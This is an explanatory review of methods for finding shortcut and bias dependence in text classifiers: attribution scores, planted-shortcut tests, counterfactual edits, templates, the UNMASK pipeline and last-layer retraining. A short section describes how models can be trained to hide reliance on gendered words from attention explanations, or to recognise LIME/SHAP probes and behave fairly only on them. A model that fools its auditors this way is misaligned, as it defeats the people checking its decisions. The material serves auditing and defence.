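LIME needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted or masked, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results:

minimise Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²

Here zᵢ is 1 if copy z contains word i and 0 otherwise, and π(z) gives more weight to copies close to the original. The fitted weight wᵢ is word i's score.

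Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For each set S of other words in the text, one calculates how much the score changes when word i joins them, and then takes a weighted average:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

This is the average change the word makes when the n words are added one by one in random order. Even a 21-word text has over a million sets S for each word, so the widely used SHAP software estimates the values, for example by sampling the sets.

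Attention weights require the least extra computation, because a transformer already computes them. They determine how much information each position takes from every other position. They don't show whether a word counts for or against a label, and a word can receive a lot of attention without affecting the decision. In the upper layers, a word's position also contains information from the words around it.

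### One biography with a shortcut

Take the sentence "With her husband, Lee treats burns" and an invented classifier that chooses between "nurse" and "surgeon". Suppose that "treats" adds 0.3 to the score for "nurse" and "burns" adds 0.8. The classifier also adds 2 if it finds a sign that the person is a woman, and either "her" or "husband" is enough:

gender part = 2 × min(1, her + husband)

To keep the arithmetic simple, we represent each word as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and assume LIME uses all possible deletions with equal weight.

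| Word | Deleting only this word | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | LIME | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| husband | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| treats | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| burns | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Deleting "her" changes nothing, because "husband" still triggers the shortcut. The gradient is zero for the same reason. Integrated gradients reaches the limit halfway along its path, so the gradient for "her" is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages 1. The Shapley value is also 1, because "her" adds 2 in the half of the orders where it comes before "husband" and nothing otherwise. Someone looking only at the first two columns would think the classifier relied on "burns", although gender supplies 2 of the 3.1 points.

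If the classifier used only "her", every method in the table would give "her" a score of 2 and "husband" a score of 0. If the developer deleted pronouns before classification, "husband" would be the only sign of gender left in this sentence, and every method would give it a score of 2.

Averaging a word's scores over a dataset shows whether such a score is typical. Suppose that in 100,000 biographies "her" occurs 40,000 times with an average score of 1.2 for "nurse", "ward" 3,000 times with an average of 1.4, and "husband" 2,000 times with an average of 1.1. The proxy word "husband" is easy to notice in a ranking by average score but easy to miss in a ranking by total score, where it has 2,200 points and "her" has 48,000. The scores must also all refer to the same label. If each score referred to the label the classifier predicted for that text, "her" would score positively in texts classified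 as "nurse" and negatively in texts classified as "surgeon", and these scores could cancel out. Neither ranking distinguishes a shortcut from a relevant word such as "ward", so a person still has to read the list.

### Testing the methods with planted shortcuts

In a real classifier, nobody knows which words truly matter, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Bastings and colleagues solved this by planting shortcuts themselves. They invented tokens that did not occur in the data and made them determine the label in one of three ways:

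- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

They created each example by inserting the tokens at random positions in a real text and setting the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve several tokens, they also inserted a single token into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that a single token would not reliably indicate the label.

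The datasets were SST-2 (film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDb (film reviews about ten times as long) and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. On each, the researchers trained BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of recurrent network) that started from GloVe vectors. To check that the models had learned the planted rules, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels followed those rules. The models were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

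Their main measure was precision, the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens that the rule requires. They also recorded how far down the ranking one had to go to find all of them. The table shows precision on the long film reviews, where choosing at random would give about 0.01 or less:

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
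|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
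| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The length of the gradient worked best for BERT on all three datasets, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests, although some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it was among the weaker methods whenever the rule involved more than one token. Success with a single token is also weak evidence of success with harder rules. For example, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision on the token-in-context rule was only 0.35 for the long reviews.

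Settings mattered about as much as the choice of method. The first two rows of the table use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each gradient to a single number. For integrated gradients on BERT, precision on the single-token rule was 0.99 with a mask baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding tokens. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. On the toxic comments, LIME's precision for single tokens in BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 copies of the text to 0.98 with 1,000.

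A method can also have reasonable precision and still rank part of a shortcut very low. In the token-in-context test on long reviews, LIME had a precision of 0.77 for BERT, but a reader had to go through the top 97 tokens on average to find both planted ones. LIME evidently often ranked one planted token high and the other much lower.

These tests are easier than the real problem in one respect, because the planted tokens determine the label completely. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead. They trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 film reviews, 0.3% of which contained the name of an actor who appeared only in positive reviews or one who appeared only in negative ones. This lowered accuracy by 33 points on test reviews that contained the actor associated with the opposite sentiment. They then compared the scores each method gave to the shortcut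 name and to a random name in the same reviews. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method, which derives its scores from the most influential attention heads, matched LIME on one measure of separation and beat it on another. It needed one pass through the model, while LIME needed 3,000. The researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these same names, so it may do less well on other shortcuts.

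### Larger models and real identity words

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested 16 variants of these methods on classifiers without a planted shortcut. The classifiers labelled online comments as toxic or not. Some were fine-tuned BERT models, and others were prompted language models such as Qwen3-4B. For each comment, the researchers replaced the words for one group with those for another, such as "black" with "white", and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A useful attribution method should give the group words large scores when this change is large.

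For race, the highest correlation between the two in BERT was 0.66, from deleting the words and ignoring the sign of the effect. The highest in Qwen3-4B was 0.32, from the length of the gradient. The mean of the gradient gave 0.06 in both models, which agrees with the results on planted shortcuts. A version of SHAP reached 0.21 in BERT and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The scores therefore contain some information about which predictions depend on race, but less in the larger model.

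The scores were less useful for choosing between classifiers. The researchers ranked several versions of each model by the average score of the group words, to see whether this identified the version whose output changed least after a swap. No method identified that version as consistently as swapping the words in a few hundred validation comments. A lower average score for "black" in one model than in another is therefore weak evidence that the first model is fairer.

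Another approach is to ask the language model itself whether stereotypes influenced its answers. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its 4,000 answers, and swapping the group words changed its predictions *less* in these cases than in the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better at judging the same answers, but still did worse than flagging the half with the largest gradient scores. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues left out models that reason in writing before they answer, because attribution methods then assign most of the importance to the model's own reasoning rather than the input text. This is a serious gap, since many current models work that way.

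### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, the researchers knew which words to look at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the user doesn't know what to look for. They worked with images, where an explanation highlights pixels instead of words, on tasks that included estimating bone age from hand X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore these signals.

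When the user knew about the tag and looked at images that contained it, the explanations highlighted it, but they often did so even for networks that did not rely on it. The researchers compared each explanation with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For dog breeds, the four methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 on networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. When the images did not contain the signal, the explanations did not clearly show that the network would react to it.

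The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For classifiers with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, so explanations made participants less enthusiastic but did not lead them to reject the classifiers. When the researchers told another group about the possible shortcuts, only one kind of explanation led to rejection, with a median of 2. This kind of explanation tests whether a network uses a concept the user has defined in advance, so it can't find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

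*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) also compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut, but argues more hopefully that some methods may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. Such a comparison would help in choosing a method, but a developer who has only one classifier and doesn't suspect a shortcut usually lacks a version without the shortcut to compare it with.

Software can list every word in a set of texts with its average score, but it has no such list for image features like a blurred background. A person still has to notice the suspicious words. In a small study by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, six annotators used explanations to judge how much predictions on 48 comments relied on racial bias. The explanations they found easiest to interpret were among the least helpful, with a correlation of 0.12 between the annotators' judgements and the measured effect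 of swapping the group words. The correlation was 0.40 for attention weights, which they found hardest to interpret.

### Why a clean explanation does not clear a model

#### Correlated words share the credit

The biography about Lee contains two signs of gender. Suppose a longer one contains five, such as "her", "husband", "mother", "sorority" and "women", and any one of them adds the full 2 points. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would then give each word 0.4, half as much as "burns". With all possible deletions weighted equally, LIME would give each only 0.125, because a gendered word affects the score only when the other four are all deleted, which rarely happens. Every explanation would put "burns" first, although gender would still contribute more than the whole description of the job. With the first two methods, a reviewer could discover this by adding up the scores of the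 gendered words, but only if they knew which words to group together.

This problem is probably common with inherited associations, because a classifier that learns to use one word will often also respond to words with similar representations. However, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues detected gender bias about as well with the scores of only a few pronouns as with a list of 222 words for each gender.

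#### Single words miss combinations

A word-level explanation shows which words mattered but not how the classifier combined them. In the ordered-pair test of Bastings and colleagues, a perfect explanation highlights the same two tokens whether the label is 0 or 1, so it doesn't show that their order decides the label.

Stereotypes also depend on combinations of words. Jeyaraj and Delany (2024), in *An Explainable Approach to Understanding Gender Stereotype Text*, fine-tuned BERT to separate sentences that express a gender stereotype from sentences that contradict one. On three datasets of 1,986 to 4,550 texts, the classifier's average recall was 70% to 78%. They combined attention and SHAP to select the three most influential words in each text. Adjectives and verbs were more prominent among these words than in the texts as a whole, and gendered words were more common among them when the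 classifier predicted a stereotype.

In "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day", the highest-scoring words were "she", "liked" and "bake", and the classifier correctly predicted a stereotype. It also predicted a stereotype for "She is outside doing yard work", although that sentence goes against the stereotype. The high score for "she" in the first sentence therefore doesn't show whether the classifier relies on a shortcut. A good classifier would give the word a high score because baking is only a stereotype in combination with the person's gender, but so would a classifier that labelled every sentence with "she" as a stereotype.

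The study's ranking is also questionable. Its formula divides a word's attention weight by its SHAP value, so a word that barely affects the prediction, according to SHAP, would get a very high score. If the formula is not a misprint, the results about adjectives and verbs may be weak evidence of what the classifier used.

#### Explanations can be manipulated

A developer may also want to hide a shortcut. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues penalised models during training for placing attention on forbidden words. In one task, the models had to tell surgeons from physicians in the Bias in Bios biographies, and the forbidden words were pronouns and titles. The attention weights on these words fell with little loss of accuracy, but the models continued to use the words. Information about them can reach the output through the positions of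 other words.

Methods that delete words have a different weakness, because a classifier can detect the artificial inputs they create. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) showed that such a classifier can make biased decisions about real cases and harmless ones about the artificial cases. The explanation then describes behaviour that no real person encounters. The paper's demonstrations used tables of personal data, but a biography with random words missing is probably just as easy to detect.

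The same thing can happen unintentionally when a developer tries to make a classifier fairer by penalising high scores for group words. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues trained BERT this way and repeated their test for race. Attention weights became much worse at identifying biased predictions, particularly when the training had penalised attention. Two other methods, deleting words and measuring the length of the gradient, still worked about as well as before. It therefore makes sense to audit a classifier with a different kind of explanation from the one used to train it. However, these models were selected for fairness, so the experiment doesn't show that any method would withstand a developer trying to defeat it.

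### Listing candidate words across a dataset

Scores for single texts become more useful if they can produce a list of words that nobody had thought to check. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, developed a procedure for this in three steps:

1. Average each word's attention weights over all the texts in which it occurs, taking into account which label the classifier predicted and with what probability. Rare words can get high averages by accident, so subtract λ / log(1 + count) from the logarithm of the result, where λ sets the size of the penalty.
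2. Apply the same classifier to a second dataset for the same task, and keep the words that are important in one dataset but not in the other. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only in the former.
3. Replace each remaining word with synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, treat the word as relevant to the task and remove it from the list.

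The third step is there because "delicious" also matters only in some datasets, although it is a perfectly good reason to call a restaurant review positive. The researchers showed the resulting words to three annotators each, who judged whether the word determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 words that the annotators considered shortcuts:

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
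|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78 | 100 | 100 |

The list for kitchen products was mostly brands and objects, such as "Cuisinart", "Pyrex" and "utensils". Using integrated gradients instead of attention in the first step gave similar results for the film and Yelp reviews.

The researchers also applied their procedure to the task of telling surgeons from physicians, using biographies that Pruthi and colleagues had selected to make gender a strong signal. The ten highest-ranked words were "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he", "reviews", "been", "favorite", "his" and "practices". Six of these are among the 12 pronouns and titles that a fair classifier should ignore, and the top 50 contained nine of the 12. Masking the shortcut words in the training data reduced the difference in accuracy between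 men and women from 5.5 points to 0.9, mostly because accuracy for women dropped from 99.5% to 92.4%. This suggests that the classifier had relied on the words, but masking them did not improve accuracy for either group.

This is a good result for a procedure that is not given the 12 words in advance. It would probably work less well on an inherited shortcut in ordinary data, because two of its assumptions are doubtful there. The second step assumes that shortcuts matter in only one dataset. But if a classifier links "she" to nursing because of its pre-training, it will probably do so in every collection of biographies, and "she" will look as dependable as "great" does in reviews. The third step assumes that replacing a shortcut word with a synonym changes the prediction. That is plausible for a brand name, but pre-training gives "wife" and "spouse" similar representations, so a classifier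 may use both in the same way. The procedure would then remove a proxy word from the list because the classifier treats its synonym the same way.

Any such list also depends on the attribution method not being strongly biased. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this by training BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences with random labels. No word or position carried any information about the label, so the top-scoring tokens should have been evenly distributed over many texts, but all six methods showed systematic biases. The plain gradient usually had the strongest position bias, and in ModernBERT it strongly favoured the start of some sequences. In a real task, which both models learned almost perfectly, position biases were mostly slight.

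This need not contradict the excellent results for gradients in BERT with planted shortcuts. A method can find a strong signal when there is one and still rank some token first when there is none. Some of the preferences may also come from the models rather than the methods, since a pre-trained model can react more strongly to one punctuation mark than to another. In either case, a high average score is stronger evidence of a shortcut if the same word does not also score highly in a classifier trained on shuffled labels.

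The words on the list are only candidate shortcuts until someone edits them in real texts and checks whether the predictions change. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses attribution scores to decide which parts of a text to change, and reports that the resulting failures often involve a model relying too heavily on names and topical keywords.

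## How can one test that a classifier depends on a word?

To find out whether a classifier uses a word, one has to change the word, run the classifier again and see whether its output changes. Counting how often the word occurs with each label can establish a correlation in the data, but the classifier may not use the word. Attribution scores can suggest which words to test.

A correlation between a word and a label does not show that a classifier uses the word. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, the model ELECTRA-Small labelled 89.4% of SNLI's sentence pairs correctly. A second copy, which saw only the second sentence of each pair, still reached 61.6%, although guessing would give about 33%. The paper concludes that this accuracy above chance probably comes from spurious correlations. But, as with the classifiers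 that never saw the caption in Proebsting and Poliak's tests, the result shows only that the second sentences contain clues to the label, not that a model given both sentences uses them.

### Measuring the change

Let x be a text that contains the word, and x′ the same text after a counterfactual edit, which removes or replaces the word but leaves the correct label as it was. If p(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y, the paired difference is

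Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

and one averages it over many texts. A negative average means that the word had been raising the probability of y. Suppose an invented classifier gives four biographies these probabilities of "nurse":

| Biography | With "she" | With "he" | Δp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

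The average is −0.12. The four biographies differ from one another much more than that, but these differences cancel because the test compares each text with itself. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error, which here gives −0.12 / 0.036 = −3.3.

Many studies count only the predictions that change. If the classifier predicts "nurse" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, only the prediction for biography C changes, although the pronoun also affected the probabilities for A and B. The swaps in *Bias in Bios* changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions, but probably affected the probabilities for many more biographies.

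### Swapped words and rewritten texts

The simplest edits swap words from a fixed list. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) defines such a test for identity words. For each pair, such as "gay" and "straight", the test swaps the two words wherever they occur and checks that the classifier's output changes by no more than a chosen tolerance. The paper describes these swaps as a narrow class of counterfactuals that reveals only some of the possible problems.

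Swapping words from a list can also produce bad English. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example from the biographies, in which "Amy received her Bachelor of Science" became "Frank received his Spinster of Science". If a classifier's prediction changes after such an edit, the cause may be the nonsensical phrase rather than the change of gender.

Language models can write better edits. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), Qian, Ross and colleagues collected 98,583 texts in which crowd workers had changed someone's gender, race or age, and trained a model to do the same. The model changes the selected word and other words that refer to the same person. In a passage about Queen Victoria, it wrote "King Victor" and changed "her mother" to "his mother". The edited passage is fluent but false, because England never had a King Victor,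 and this would matter if the task were to detect misinformation.

Fluent edits can also change something relevant without anyone noticing. The rewriting model in the "Spinster" example kept Frank's Bachelor of Science but turned his Bachelor of Nursing into a Master of Nursing. More recent work therefore adds safeguards. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), a second language model evaluates each rewrite, and a program checks, for example, that the gendered words match the intended edit and that the rewrite is 0.75 to 1.30 times as long as the original.

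#### Proxy words

Swapping only the pronouns can fail to reveal that a classifier uses gender, because proxy words for gender stay in the text. In the invented biography of Lee, for example, "husband" was enough to trigger the shortcut, so changing the pronoun may have no effect. Qian and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged because they are only statistically associated with a gender.

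*A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) changes the gender information in a model's representation of a biography and converts the result back into text, so its edits aren't limited to a list of words. Adding the resulting texts to the training data reduced the true-positive-rate gaps more than deleting overt gender markers did. This suggests that proxy words contribute to the gaps, but such broad edits may also alter details of the person's work, which might make the original label wrong.

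### Templates

A template is a sentence with a slot for an identity term, such as "Some people are ___". Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in the classifier's scores must come from the terms. *Studying the impacts of pre-training using ChatGPT-generated text on downstream tasks* (2023) describes one widely used collection, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which has 8,640 sentences for testing race and gender bias.

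*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tests toxicity classifiers on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made from templates and 50 identity terms. It compares two versions of the classifier behind Perspective API, a service that scores online comments. The first version often gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences with words such as "gay" and "transgender". The later version, whose developers had tried to reduce this bias, still did this, but less often.

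The developers later had native speakers write templates in 12 languages. For each term, they measured the probability that the classifier rates a toxic sentence without the term as more toxic than a harmless sentence with it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports a probability of 0.5 or lower, which is no better than chance, for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual".

Templates are much simpler than real comments, and tests often use few of them. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) examines tests based on as few as seven templates for sentiment and five for toxicity. A classifier might respond to an identity term in a four-word sentence, where it has few other words to use, but not in a long comment, or the reverse. In experiments by Webster and colleagues, adding gender-swapped sentences to the pre-training text almost removed the bias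 on the sentence-similarity templates and weakened it on the coreference templates, but did not reduce the gaps on real biographies.

### UNMASK

All these tests need someone to choose the words. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate that choice as well as the test. Their main experiments use MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The procedure has five steps:

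1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description of the pattern, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary. The program then merges near-duplicates.
3. Statistical tests look for patterns associated with a label in 70% of the examples, and repeat the test on the remaining 30%. The ten best patterns go forward.
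4. A screening test uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A pattern passes if the classifier wrongly chooses the associated label more often for these examples than for a control group without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label without knowing what it should be. The researchers count a pattern as confirmed if the average probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points and the paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

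On MNLI, the first step produced 625 candidate patterns, of which 172 reached the statistical tests. Because each pattern is a piece of code, it can count examples, check edits and later sort the training data into groups.

#### Correlation in MNLI

The statistical tests measure association by the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the label with the pattern) / (odds of the label without it)

One rule returns true if the second sentence contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "no" or "didn't". It applied to 31.6% of contradictions, and 53% of the pairs it applied to were contradictions. In a balanced set of 900 pairs, that is about 95 contradictions and 84 other pairs with a negation word, and 205 contradictions and 516 other pairs without one. The odds ratio is therefore (95/84) / (205/516), or about 2.85, close to the 2.86 that Ravuru and Srivastava report. Their introduction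 gives this figure for "never" alone, but their tables give it for the whole rule, which is more likely to be correct.

#### Which patterns the classifiers used

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same ones in all three training runs. The table shows five of the patterns. The Δp values are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

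| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Average Δp | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
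| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio but failed the test with both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that models don't necessarily use strong correlations in the data. But the average shift for BERT was about as large as for negation words. With only 27 examples, the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of this size, so the result is inconclusive.

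The pattern above it is better evidence for their point. RoBERTa was trained on the same labelled data and tested on the same edits as BERT, but its probabilities hardly changed (t = −0.11).

#### How good were the edits?

A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from MNLI and a second dataset of online comments. Of these, 98 removed the pattern and 94 left the correct label unchanged. Most of the errors were in MNLI, where five of 50 edits changed the meaning too much, for instance by turning "never" into "rarely". Such errors could account for much of the measured effect of negation words, which was 7.9 points. If one edit in ten weakened a real contradiction and lowered its probability by 50 points, those edits alone would contribute 5 points to the average.

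Many edits also remove several patterns at once. In one example, the second sentence uses "neither" and "no one knows" to deny that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead, which removes four of the ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper limit on the effect of each pattern.

The same example shows how the test could underestimate an effect. "Cannot" and "unknown" are negative words that the rule doesn't list. A classifier that had learned from pre-training to treat "cannot" like "not" might respond to both versions in the same way, because the edited version would still trigger the shortcut.

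#### Why sentiment gave no confirmed patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the procedure to BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. It found strong correlations with words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and they had enough examples to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDb. The edits confirmed none of these patterns, and the average shifts were only −0.26 and −0.67 points.

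The researchers expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. The test shows that the classifier did not depend on those particular words when the sentiment stayed the same. It doesn't show that BERT ignores "excellent", because an edit that removes the word has to keep the review positive, and BERT can respond to the approval in the rest of the text.

The test also cannot show whether a dependence is legitimate. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the largest shift came from a rule for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points. UNMASK counts this as a shortcut, but an insult is often a good reason to call a comment toxic.

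### Repairing the last layer

The confirmed rules can also help to repair a classifier, using a method called deep feature reweighting. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, developed it in three steps:

1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. Freeze all its layers except the output layer, and discard that one.
3. Train a new output layer on a smaller dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

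In the earlier example with two features, the model would keep its representations of both occupation and gender, and the balanced data would push the weight on gender towards zero.

This works only if the frozen layers have learned the relevant features despite the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with bird photographs in which waterbirds always appeared on water and landbirds always on land. The network's accuracy on the worst group was 38.4% when the backgrounds no longer matched, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

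The researchers divided the comments in CivilComments into 16 overlapping groups, based on whether a comment was toxic and which of eight identities it mentioned. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. With human labels for the identities, the repair raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1% but lowered its average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%.

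Ravuru and Srivastava replaced the human labels with their rules. For each rule, they took equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments with and without the pattern, and trained the new output layer on all these comments.

| Classifier | Source of the groups | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Human labels | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| BERT (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Nine rules | 59.0% | 71.8% |
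| RoBERTa (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Ten rules | 55.7% | 72.1% |

The rules worked about as well as the human labels. Six of the ten rules contained identity words, and together they covered all eight identities except "male" and "female". By contrast, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. Groups based on high-PMI words that had passed the same statistical tests gave BERT a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%.

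The search for patterns contributed more to this success than the edits did. A stricter test, in which each edit removed only one pattern, failed to confirm one of the ten rules for BERT. Leaving that rule out raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

The same repair failed on MNLI. BERT's accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new output layer can't correct patterns spread across three labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues had improved worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 65.9% to 74.7% using groups based on negation words.

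A network may also discard useful information before its last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrained classifiers on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Where did the dependence come from?

Even a perfect edit tests only the finished classifier, so it can't show where an association came from. If the probability of "nurse" falls when "she" becomes "he", the classifier could have learned the association from the pre-training text, from the labelled biographies, or from both.

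UNMASK is particularly unsuited to finding shortcuts inherited from pre-training, because it keeps only patterns that correlate with a label in the labelled data. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of "gay" from their fine-tuning data, the pre-trained classifier still treated the word much as before. UNMASK could not have found this shortcut, because a rule for "gay" would have matched no training examples.

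The difference between BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI suggests that pre-training affects which patterns a classifier learns from its labelled data. But the two models differ in training method as well as pre-training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) has a similar limitation. After fine-tuning on the same Bengali sentiment data, a multilingual BERT model consistently favoured Indian identities, while a model specialised in Bengali favoured Bangladeshi ones.

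To separate the effects of the pre-training text and the task data, one would have to vary the two independently, keep the architecture the same, and test every resulting classifier with the same edits. Changing only one may make little difference if the other is enough to produce the shortcut.

#### A comparison that varied both

Qian and colleagues ran such a comparison. They used their rewriting model to change references to gender, race and age in RoBERTa's pre-training text, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They then fine-tuned both models on original and rewritten task data. The table shows the average percentage of predictions that changed when they edited group words in the test texts, across five tasks that included sentiment and entailment:

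| Pre-training text | Original task data | Rewritten task data |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 GB | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| Rewritten, 16 GB | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| Original, 160 GB | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| Rewritten, 160 GB | 3.57 | 3.19 |

When the task data was left unchanged, rewriting the pre-training text reduced the changes at both corpus sizes, so some of the dependence seems to have come from pre-training. Rewriting the task data had a somewhat larger effect. The researchers describe the two effects as additive, but this holds only for the smaller corpus. With the larger corpus, 160 GB of text, rewriting the pre-training text made almost no difference once the task data had been rewritten.

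These differences are small, and some rest on very few examples. The film review results differ by multiples of about 0.51 points, which suggests that only about 200 test sentences mentioned a group. A one-point difference would then be about two sentences. The same model rewrote both the training and test texts, so FairBERTa may have had an advantage from training on text in that model's style. The 160 GB comparison is less well controlled because it uses the published RoBERTa instead of a version that Qian and colleagues trained themselves.

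#### Comparisons that varied only the pre-training text

Other researchers have kept the task data fixed and changed the pre-training text. Webster and colleagues used gender-swapped sentences, and Ali and colleagues used Wikipedia and Common Crawl. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied language models with different political leanings and reported that biases in the pre-training text carried over into classifiers for hate speech and misinformation.

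An altered corpus can still contain the association. Webster and colleagues measured how many of a model's sentence completions depended on gender. Swapping gendered words in the pre-training text reduced the average number of these completions per template from 1.0 to 0.1 for nouns such as "poetess", but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for first names, which the swaps had not covered. A classifier built on such a model could still get information about gender from names.

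None of these studies tested pronoun edits on an occupation classifier while varying both the pre-training text and the labelled biographies. That experiment would show most directly how much of a classifier's association between "she" and "nurse" came from the pre-training text.

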